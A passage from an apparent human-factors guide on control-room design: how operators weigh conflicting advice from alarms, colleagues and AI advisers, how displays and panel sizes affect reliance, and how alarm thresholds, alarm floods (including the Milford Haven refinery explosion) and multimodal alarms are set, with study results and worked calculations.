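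The operator also has to tell a source when its advice is rejected. The Tupolev crew did not tell the controller that TCAS had told them to climb, so he repeated his instruction without knowing about the conflict. Standard radio phrases existed for reporting a TCAS manoeuvre, but none covered a crew following the controller against TCAS, because the system was designed so that no crew would do this. Sites should still prepare a phrase for such cases, because people break rules under pressure and others need to know when they have.

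On the telephone, the caller and the operator should exchange readings before opinions. The caller should name the equipment and give the reading and the time. The operator should repeat these and say what the desk's screens show. If the screens differ from the caller's reading, the operator should test the alarm and call back. The table applies these rules to conflicts at a grid desk and in a cockpit.

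| Conflict | Source that prevails | Who may override | What the operator says |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS and a controller give opposite instructions | TCAS | The crew, only for a listed exception such as a ground warning | To the controller: "Unable, following TCAS" |
| An alarm sounds and a colleague sees no problem | The alarm, until a separate reading settles the matter | The operator, after the check | To the colleague: "Alarm on line 12, you see no overload, I am checking the second meter" |
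| A caller reports a fault and the alarm is silent | The caller, until the alarm passes a test | The supervisor, who logs the reason | To the caller: "You have line 12 off at 14:27, I have no alarm, I am testing it and will call back" |
| Two aids recommend opposite switching actions | Neither, unless the site has ranked them for this case | The operator, after comparing their input data | To the room: "The aids disagree on line 12, no switching until I have checked the data" |

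## Showing several judgements of the same event

An operator has to notice that two sources disagree before applying a rule about which one prevails, and whether they notice depends on the display. A designer with several judgements of one event can have software fuse them into one verdict, show each judgement separately, or show the fused verdict and indicate when its sources disagree.

An operator can read a fused verdict at a glance, and software can use the combination formulas given earlier to weight each source by its quality and allow for shared errors. Separate verdicts let the operator use knowledge the software lacks, for example that a maintenance team is recalibrating one of the meters that morning. But the operator then has to weigh the verdicts, and may treat two tools that draw on the same forecast as independent.

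A fused verdict can also hide useful information. With the two independent grid aids from the earlier calculations, the chance of an overload is about 0.003% if both are silent and 1% if only one sounds, which is more than 300 times as high. A fused yes-or-no verdict would be "no overload" in both cases. A fused percentage would show the difference, but the operator still would not learn that one of the aids must be wrong and may have a broken meter. This argument for revealing disagreement assumes that operators respond sensibly when they see sources agree or disagree, and recent experiments give some reason to doubt that.

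### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With five such advisers, it is right 84% of the time.

The reliability of a majority in any single case depends on its margin, because opposing votes from equally good independent advisers cancel out. A 3–2 majority is therefore right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser alone. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, as is a unanimous panel of three, and a unanimous panel of five is right 99% of the time. These figures are averages over all questions. Reports of rare events are much less trustworthy, as they are with a single aid. At a base rate of 1%, the majority of a three-adviser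 panel would be right less than 4% of the time when it reports an event.

Voting helps less when advisers are trained on the same data, because they tend to fail on the same cases. They usually also receive the same inputs. If those inputs lack the fact that decides a case, all the advisers will tend to get it wrong, even if they were trained on different data.

Suppose that in half of all cases such a shared cause leads every adviser to the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently. A majority of three is then right 74% of the time and a majority of five 77%. Unanimity loses even more value. Three independent advisers agree in 37% of cases and are right in 93% of those. Three advisers with the shared cause agree in about 69% of cases and are right in only 76% of those, so the operator sees agreement more often, but it is weaker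 evidence that the answer is right.

### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports online experiments with 348 participants on how people use such panels. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether somebody would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind. For each case, they first answered alone, then read each adviser's answer and written explanation, and then kept or changed their answer.

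The advisers were decision trees, simple models that classify a case through a series of questions. Each was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. The researchers picked trees whose answers varied, but all the trees for a task were trained on the same 500 cases and given the same profiles, so their errors very probably overlapped.

In the part of the study that varied panel size, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. In the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median was 64% with one and 68% with three. Panel size made no reliable difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task.

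If the advisers were independent, going from one to three would add 8 points to the majority's accuracy. Participants' own accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points. Overlap in the advisers' errors and participants' reluctance to follow the majority probably each explain part of the shortfall. In the dating task, the median participant with three advisers would have done better by copying any one of them.

The table shows how often participants switched to the panel's majority answer when it differed from their own first answer.

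| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous panels strongly influenced participants even when the panels were wrong. In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers agreed on the wrong answer, compared with 60% when one dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Psychologists call this conformity. People may conform because they think the majority is better informed or because disagreeing feels uncomfortable, and participants mentioned both reasons in their comments. The first reason is sound if the advisers are independent, but the advisers in these tasks were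 not.

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views, since a single dissent in a panel of five reduced the pressure to conform. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because although switching fell clearly in two of the three tasks, participants did not become reliably better at keeping a correct answer against a wrong majority. In the reoffending task, participants who had first disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time after unanimous advice and only 37% after a 4–1 split. Some of this drop occurs because split votes tend to be on harder cases. Still, a 4–1 majority is usually strong evidence, and a display that emphasises the one dissenter may discourage operators from following it.

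After reading explanations from five advisers who split 3–2, participants were no more accurate than before the advice in any task, and they were clearly less confident in two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 majority is no stronger evidence than one adviser's judgement, even under ideal conditions. Participants seem to have given it less weight than that, since they switched answers less often than people with a single adviser.

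The other 88 participants had panels of three aids with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not reliably change accuracy or switching, so designers have little reason to give aids personalities.

### When agreement builds up

During an incident, sources may also come to agree one after another. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed statements with three AI agents in four rounds of group chat. For some participants, all three agents opposed their opinion throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third group, one agent opposed the participant's opinion at first, a second switched to opposing it in round three, and the last did so in round four.

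On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most, shifting them 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than growing opposition did. Confidence rose later with growing opposition, but by the end it was 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a single opponent. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when there is no new information. They measured how far participants' opinions moved but not whether those opinions became more accurate, so some of the movement may have been justified. Some participants suspected the agents of coordinating and held on to their own view more firmly, or dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men".

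The same could easily happen at a grid desk. When a new forecast arrives, each tool that uses it changes its recommendation at its next update. Over ten minutes, the operator sees three tools arrive at the same recommendation, although only the forecast has changed. Lee and Lee propose marking which agents share tools, memory or sources, and briefly recording why an agent changed its position. They have not tested either idea, but both are easy to try.

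### Splitting a fused verdict into its parts

A single AI system that combines different kinds of data can also produce several judgements of the same case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit from seeing these judgements separately. Each of their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI model had assessed every car three times: from photographs, from technical data, and from both together (the fused verdict). Half of the participants saw only the fused verdict, and the other half also saw the two partial ones. Half of each group also received written explanations.

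The researchers chose the cars so that the fused verdict was right 75% of the time both when the partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the AI was right.

| Response | Parts agree, hidden | Parts agree, shown | Parts disagree, hidden | Parts disagree, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct fused verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
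| Rejected a wrong fused verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the parts agreed about a car, showing them made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points because the AI was usually right. Per 100 cars, participants accepted about 7 more correct verdicts and caught about 3 fewer errors. Showing the parts therefore does more harm than good if following a wrong verdict is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it usually will be at a monitoring post where the wrong verdict is a missed overload.

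Across all the cars, average accuracy ranged from 61.8% with the fused verdict alone to 66.9% with the parts and explanations. Always copying the AI would have given 75%. Showing the parts raised accuracy by 2.2 points overall, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants did not change their behaviour when they saw the parts disagree. In this experiment they were right not to, because errors were no more likely when the parts disagreed. They also received no feedback that could teach them what disagreement meant. In a real system, disagreement often does predict errors, and operators who have learned this might well use it. The experiment gives better evidence that people take agreement as proof without checking whether the sources are independent, since all three assessments came from the same model.

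Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. This seems sensible, though it is untested. But operators who know that the system flags conflicts will assume the sources agree when they see no flag, so some of the unjustified persuasion may return.

### Second opinions

Control rooms most often use the smallest panel of advisers, a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some participants also saw another person's answer, which matched the AI's in about 77%, 51% or 30% of cases, depending on the group.

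People with a second opinion followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their accuracy stayed about the same. They agreed with the AI less when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but did not agree with the AI more when the second opinion supported it. They also took longer when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

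In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This made little difference. Accuracy fell slightly but reliably in two of the four groups that had a second opinion.

Part of the problem was that the second opinions were poor. On yes-or-no questions, an adviser who agrees with a 75% accurate AI only 30% of the time can be right at most 55% of the time, so participants would have done well to ignore such an adviser. The median time for the whole first experiment was also only 176 seconds. Reading twenty reviews of nearly 300 words each in that time would mean reading about 2,000 words a minute. Most participants must have skimmed, so they are a poor model for an operator studying a network map.

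In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI advice less often and did not reject correct advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than the main comparisons, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who do not. Offering the option did not lengthen decisions on average, which is a reason to show further opinions only on request.

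People may give a second AI more weight when they make numerical forecasts. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that participants with one adviser, a company's AI, gave it 65% of the weight and their own forecast 35%. With a personal AI assistant as second adviser, they still gave their own forecast 35%, but the company's AI fell to 37% and the assistant got the other 28%. If both AIs had used the same data, participants would have gained almost nothing from the second, and their own forecast might have been the only independent one.

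### Fused tracks in counter-drone displays

The same design problem arises at counter-drone posts, which use radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones to find small drones near airports and other sensitive sites. According to *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026), operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond.

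One recommendation, drawn from trials of systems from several suppliers, is to fuse the sensors' data into one track per object and show the tracks on a map that is always visible. In this design, each track's symbol fades as its data get older, and an outline shows how uncertain the position is. Small bars show how much each sensor contributes to the result. When the operator selects a track, a camera turns to the object and the sensor readings open, so the operator can check the result in one action. Each high-priority alert comes with the latest camera frame, a short track history and any radio identification. If the software reclassifies an object, a brief note gives the reason.

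Doroftei and colleagues report that one-action checking and collected evidence had a measurable impact in the trials, but they publish no times or error rates, so readers cannot tell how much each feature helps. Their recommendations are plausible, and they come from working systems, which most of the online experiments did not use.

In the contribution bars, a long bar for radar and a short one for the camera show which sensor counted most, but not whether the camera image looks like a bird. To reveal disagreement, the display needs to show each sensor's classification as well as its weight. It also needs a separate mark for a sensor that has too little information to classify the object. A drone flying a programmed route may send no radio signal, so a silent radio receiver should not count as evidence against a drone.

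Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer errors than decision trees trained on one data set. Bad weather can still degrade several of them at once, since rain weakens radar signals and obscures a camera's view. A fusion rule tuned on clear days would then produce confidence estimates that are too high, and the display should lower them.

### Should operators commit to their own judgement first?

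A verdict that operators see before the evidence may influence how they read everything else. An obvious remedy is to ask them to record their own judgement first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people decide faster and feel more confident when the AI answers first, but accept fewer of its errors when they answer first.

In the second experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles, choosing medicines for fictional aliens. Some worked with a countdown on the screen. The best medicine scored 1 and a second-best one 0.5, and the AI's advice scored 0.70 on average.

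| Measure | Advice first, no countdown | Own answer first, no countdown | Advice first, countdown | Own answer first, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 79 s | 41 s | 55 s |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |

Whether people answered before or after seeing the advice made no reliable difference when there was no countdown. With a countdown, people who answered first followed bad advice much less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, an increase of about a third, and their scores were not reliably better. In 20 minutes, they would finish about 22 puzzles, compared with 29 for those who saw the advice first.

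The benefit of answering before seeing the advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised these people's accuracy from 55% to 70% but did not help the others.

Other studies support the finding that advice has more influence under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts appeared to give more weight to an AI's estimate when they were short of time. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rejected wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10. Operators under time pressure are therefore more likely to need their own first judgement, but they have less time to form it.

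Committing first may have a different drawback for experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 professional veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images. Some saw the AI's assessment at once, and others only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

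The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it was not a good outcome. Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's did not lengthen the task, perhaps because so few radiologists went back to change anything. With 19 people divided between two groups, small differences in time or accuracy could easily go undetected. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the order hardly mattered for life-threatening findings, which suggests that experts check the most important things themselves whether they see the AI's judgement before or after making their own.

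In a live control room, the effect of the delay depends on the kind of decision. An operator who makes 30 decisions in a shift and spends 14 extra seconds on each loses seven minutes, which is probably acceptable at a grid desk. A counter-drone operator with only 30 seconds to decide would lose nearly half of that time. The 14-second figure comes from puzzles with all the information on one screen, whereas a first diagnosis of a network fault could take several minutes.

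For planned actions, such as rerouting power later in the day, the operator could note a preferred action and one reason before opening the tool's recommendation. This does not suit alarms, because delaying them until the operator has formed an opinion would defeat their purpose. If two people are on duty, one can judge the raw readings while the other works with the aid, and they can compare answers afterwards. This keeps one human judgement independent without delaying the first response.

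### Choosing a form of display

Before choosing, the designer should group the sources that share a sensor, a forecast or training data. In the Dutch grid desk example, where three sources seemed to form a majority against two, a grouped display would have three rows. The first would show the meter reading of 110% beside the alarm limit of 120%. The second would combine the forecast and the AI recommendation, and show the forecast's age. The third would show the colleague's report. The operator would then see that two of the three groups gave cause for concern.

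Most of the evidence comes from online volunteers doing untimed tasks, usually with two possible answers and frequent events. The table below is therefore a reasoned starting point for a site's own trial with trained staff. Shared errors are "strong" if their correlation is about 0.5 or more, or if the verdicts depend on a common input. If nobody has measured the correlation, it is safer to assume strong shared errors.

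| Time to decide | Shared errors | Number of sources | Form of display | Own judgement first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Any | Any | One fused verdict or instruction, with a warning if a source has failed | No |
| Tens of seconds | Weak | Two or more | Fused verdict that flags disagreement, with the evidence one action away | No |
| Tens of seconds | Strong | Two or more | Fused verdict that allows for shared errors, with no vote count and a flag only for conflicts between groups | No |
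| Minutes | Weak | Two or three | Separate verdicts, each with its data source and the age of its data | Yes, for planned actions |
| Minutes | Weak | Four or more | Fused verdict with the size of the majority, and the reasons on both sides on request | Yes, for planned actions |
| Minutes | Strong | Two or more | One verdict for each group of related sources, with the groups side by side | Yes, for planned actions |

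## Sharing attention and setting alarms across many channels

Even a well-designed display of one event is useful only while the operator is looking at it. An operator responsible for 20 power lines cannot look at all of them at once, so they must choose where to look and depend on alarms for the rest. The designer influences both through the display layout and alarm thresholds.

### Where people look

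The faster a reading changes, the more often an operator has to look at it. Senders quantified this in the 1960s using a theorem from signal processing. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times a second, an observer needs at least 2 × W looks a second to reconstruct it. A dial with a W of 0.48 therefore needs about 58 looks a minute, and one with a W of 0.03 needs about four.

In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials, and the number of looks was fairly close to this prediction. When five others watched six dials, the number of looks still rose steadily with W, but much less steeply. These students looked at the slowest dial about 12 times a minute, three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about 28 times, half as often as necessary. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) discusses two explanations. People may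 forget where a slow pointer was and look again. They may also read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks they need. The second explanation fits the fastest dial well, but it cannot explain why the two experiments differed.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. The results closely resembled Senders's, but the students' chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed at that moment rather than on a fixed schedule. Their glances also matched the theory better when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at its edges.

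Wickens and colleagues had combined such influences in the SEEV model, which predicts where people look from salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head have to move), expectancy (how often the person expects a change) and value (how important it is not to miss a change). Neither Senders nor Eisma and colleagues tested the effect of value, because all their dials were equally important.

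How often people look at an instrument may not show how important it is, which matters for anyone who uses eye tracking to design a desk. Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and treated frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Designers later used the results to place the frequently viewed instruments in the middle of the panel. Moray objected that the pilots may have looked at these instruments often simply because the pointers moved quickly.

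A model by Carbonell combines each channel's speed of change with its value. The operator should look next at the channel with the highest risk, which is the chance that it has passed its limit since the last look multiplied by the harm from missing this. Suppose the chance of an overload on line A grows by 1 percentage point for every minute without a look, and missing an overload does 10 units of harm. On line B, the chance grows by only 0.1 points a minute, but a miss does 200 units of harm because the line supplies a hospital. After five minutes, the risk is 0.5 units on line A and 1 unit on line B, so line B is more urgent even though the chance of an overload grows ten times as fast on line A. An operator whose eyes follow movement will tend to neglect line B, so it particularly needs a good alarm.

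### Operators who change what they see

Real operators choose where to look and also change the display, which these models treat as fixed. For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw, Vicente and colleagues observed operators during normal running at two nuclear plants with different control rooms. The main difficulty was working out which of the many changes on the panels to pursue, since most were unimportant, rather than spotting a faint abnormal sign on an otherwise quiet panel.

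Operators at both plants had developed similar ways of coping. They made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes, created new information and used the equipment to remind themselves of things. A grid operator could do the same by setting a temporary alarm at 105% on a line likely to become heavily loaded, hiding repeated messages from a meter under repair, and leaving one graph open as a reminder.

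In terms of the SEEV model, these operators adjusted salience themselves, using what they knew about the plant that day. Locking every alarm setting would take this ability away. But a temporary setting is dangerous if the next shift doesn't know about it, so the system should list all these changes at handover and cancel them after a set time. Operators also may not have time to prepare cues in an emergency.

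### Watching aids of different quality

When each channel has its own aid, operators also have to decide how closely to watch each one. In theory, they should check less reliable aids more often. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do this. Its 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload.

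Participants spread their attention about equally across the three displays throughout the experiment, even though the aids were not equally reliable. Assuming each aid made the same number of judgements, the 70% reliable aid made 60% of all the errors and the 95% reliable aid made 10%. Participants detected errors about equally well whatever the aid's reliability, but less well under high workload.

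Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several aids. People looked at all three aids equally, but this is weaker evidence for system-wide trust than trust ratings would be. People may know that one aid is worse and still look at it as much as the others, for example because every display keeps showing new material.

Participants failed to notice an aid's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm draws attention to the display where the operator can see that it is wrong, while the operator must already be looking at the right channel to notice a miss.

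Greater reliability does not solve this problem. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. With one error of each kind, some of the gap could be because the miss was harder to spot. Still, an operator is a weak safeguard against rare misses. The grid aid from the earlier calculations misses 5 of every 100 overloads, and an operator who caught 34% of those would find fewer than two.

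### Complacency or good use of time

Researchers often describe a failure to check automation as complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

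After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently in both cases. The problem therefore seems to come from competing tasks, and not simply from boredom. Adding a telephone or a second screen to an operator's desk could make the operator check an automated aid less, even if the aid stays the same.

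But an operator can miss a failure without being careless, because looking at one thing means not looking at another. At the grid desk, an overload is present in about 1 in 1,900 checks where the aid raises no alarm. If each look at the raw readings takes 10 seconds, the operator would need more than five hours of looking, on average, to find one overload the aid missed. If the aid detected only 70% of overloads, it would take about 52 minutes. An operator with other useful work should therefore check the better aid less often, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result.

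To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to show that they looked less often than they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this by calculating the best pattern of looks for a flight simulation with one automated task. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this ideal, which supports the claim that they were complacent. However, they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

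In that model, the reliability of the automation doesn't change the best pattern of looks. This conflicts with the grid calculation, in which a more reliable aid needs fewer looks. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends on how much effort the researcher assumes a look takes and how much harm a miss does. A site can avoid this argument by setting those values itself and telling operators how often to check each silent aid.

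### Setting the threshold

When a low threshold produces many false alarms, operators stop responding. Wickens and Colcombe call this the cry-wolf effect, a term from Breznitz. With a high threshold, the alarm misses more real problems, so operators can't rely as much on the absence of an alarm.

The table shows the trade-off for one operator with 20 lines. Each line has its own grid aid, which checks it every ten minutes, making 1,440 checks in a 12-hour shift. At the base rate of 1%, about 14 of these checks involve an overload. The last column assumes that the share of alarms operators act on equals the share that are real. If 16% of alarms are real, operators act on 16% of them, without knowing which ones are real. This assumption is invented and probably pessimistic.

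| Threshold (c) | Alarms per shift | Share that are real | Overloads without an alarm | Overloads the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 16% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 31% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 53% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 75% | 4.7 | 7.3 |

An operator who responded to every alarm would do best at the lowest threshold and act on nearly all the overloads. Under the pessimistic assumption, the highest of the four settings is best. Raising the threshold further, to 1.6, would reduce the last figure to 6.7, because too many overloads would cause no alarm. The right threshold therefore depends on how operators at the site respond to false alarms, so the site has to measure that response.

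A silent line is about six times as likely to be overloaded at the highest setting as at the lowest (0.33% against 0.05%). An operator who has learned to rely on silence needs to know this when an engineer changes the threshold. Otherwise they will keep checking silent lines as rarely as before.

The 20 lines don't all need the same threshold. Lowering it from 1.2 to 0.8 adds about 4 false alarms for each additional overload reported. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 adds about 14, and from 0.4 to 0, about 51. Accepting 51 false alarms to catch one more overload may be worthwhile on the hospital's line, but not on a line with plenty of backup. A designer with a fixed limit on total alarms should lower thresholds where accepting each extra false alarm prevents the most harm.

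### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

The results of the eight-gauge test and Ross's experiment suggest that false alarms do more damage to operators' use of the aids. *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), a study of a rail network's electrical control room, describes false alarms and floods of alarms as major obstacles to diagnosing faults and acting on them.

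A miss does more damage than a false alarm because operators are less likely to correct it. Misses may reduce trust in an aid only slightly in experiments partly because participants often overlook them. An operator who learns of a miss from the investigation of a real accident may react much more strongly.

An alarm's threshold should depend on what happens after a miss. If a second safeguard will catch the problem, or the operator will see it on the next routine check, a high threshold is reasonable. If the damage is severe and develops within minutes, the threshold should be low, and the designer should offset the extra false alarms by removing less important alarms.

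### Graded alarms

An alarm with more than one level avoids part of this dilemma. Suppose the 20 grid aids report "possible overload" when the evidence passes the lowest threshold in the table and "likely overload" when it passes the highest. In one shift, the operator gets about 13 "likely" alarms, 75% of them real, and 72 "possible" ones, 6% of them real. The operator can respond to the "likely" alarms at once and check the "possible" ones when there is time.

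Participants in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulation* performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted them more. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* reports the same advantage among undergraduates who diagnosed simple and complex faults in a simplified simulation. Both studies come from Idaho National Laboratory, so they are not fully independent, and students in a simplified plant handle far fewer alarms than real operators do.

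A named level may be easier to act on than the bare numbers that did not help Bartlett and McCarley's participants. A site can make the levels clearer by telling operators how often each has been right, for example "3 in 4 of these were real last year". The 72 lower-level "possible" alarms should also appear without a sound, or they will interrupt the operator as much as before.

### From 20 aids to thousands of alarm points

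A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one aid adds up across many. If each of 20 independent aids has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in that hour is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Over a 12-hour shift, this chance rises to 91%, and the operator can expect two or three false alarms.

An industrial plant may have thousands of alarm points, each with its own limit. At the same 1% rate, an operator responsible for 4,000 points would get 40 false alarms an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Reducing the total to six alarms an hour would require each point to raise a false alarm no more than about once in four weeks, even if there were no real alarms.

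Under the main standards, roughly six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator. These standards are EEMUA 191, a British industry guide first published in 1999, the American standard ISA-18.2, and the international standard IEC 62682, which largely follows ISA-18.2.

| Situation | Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | About 6 an hour | Very likely acceptable |
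| Normal running, on average | About 12 an hour | The most an operator can manage, under ISA-18.2 |
| Normal running, on average | More than 60 an hour | Very likely unacceptable, under EEMUA 191 |
| Any ten minutes | More than 10 | An alarm flood, which should occur less than about 1% of the time |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably abandon the alarm system, under EEMUA 191 |

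The limits are rules of thumb that count every alarm equally. If a response at the grid desk takes eight minutes, six alarms an hour occupy the operator for 48 minutes. A site should therefore multiply the number of alarms it expects per hour by its own response times before accepting the standard figure.

The average alarm rate is also a poor guide to floods. If alarms arrived independently at six an hour, more than ten would fall within ten minutes about once in 2,000 years. Even at 40 an hour, this would happen in only about 8% of ten-minute periods. Real floods are common because alarms share causes. When a pump stops, the flow, pressure and temperature all pass their limits, and each triggers its own alarm. Most of these alarms are correct, so reducing false alarms will not prevent a flood. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the International Association of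 Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), still lists alarm overload as a challenge.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on the morning of 24 July 1994. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion and fires injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. According to the official investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

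That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators had divided the alarms equally, each would have received 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood in the later standards. Even glancing at each one would have left them no time to work out what the alarms had in common.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control screens also gave no overview of the process.

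Better alarms alone might therefore not have prevented the explosion. With a wrong valve reading, the operators could have handled every alarm correctly and still misunderstood the plant. An overview comparing the flow of liquid into and out of each vessel could have revealed the contradiction, because it would not have depended on the valve's signal.

Some experimental evidence also favours overviews. In *Identification of operator behavior through signal detection theory in a multitasking environment*, participants watched 52 refinery gauges for abnormal readings while doing several other tasks. They trained and practised for three days before two days of testing. People with an overview display detected signals better than those with a schematic display. But their sensitivity fell when the number of alarm events doubled from 12 to 24, so the overview did not protect them from overload.

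### Getting an alarm noticed

After reducing the number of alarms, a designer can make the remaining ones more noticeable. *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* (Cun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared flashing visual alarms, spoken alarms and wrist vibration. The 22 participants followed a simulated take-off routine and had eight seconds to press the right key after each alarm. The alarm came at one of four moments in the routine, and at one of these moments participants also had to answer a routine call.

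| Alarm | Correct responses out of 88 | Missed alarms | Put the alarm before the routine call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 67 | 18 | 14 of 22 |
| Sound | 83 | 2 | 20 of 22 |
| Visual and sound | 85 | 2 | 17 of 22 |
| Visual and vibration | 84 | 2 | 18 of 22 |
| Sound and vibration | 87 | 0 | 13 of 22 |
| All three | 85 | 0 | 17 of 22 |

Sixteen of the 18 missed visual alarms came at one moment, just after participants had completed a fairly easy step. Cun and colleagues suggest that the participants had relaxed. Nobody missed an alarm at that moment if it included sound or vibration. Relying on a flashing symbol alone is therefore risky even when the operator is not busy.

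Cun and colleagues recommend combining all three. The combination gave the fastest responses at the point when most people missed the visual alarm, and participants rated it highest, but sound with vibration produced slightly more correct responses. Sound alone was best at making people put the alarm first, though its advantage was statistically significant only over the visual alarm, in a separate comparison of those two. Every trial contained exactly one alarm, so participants knew one was coming.

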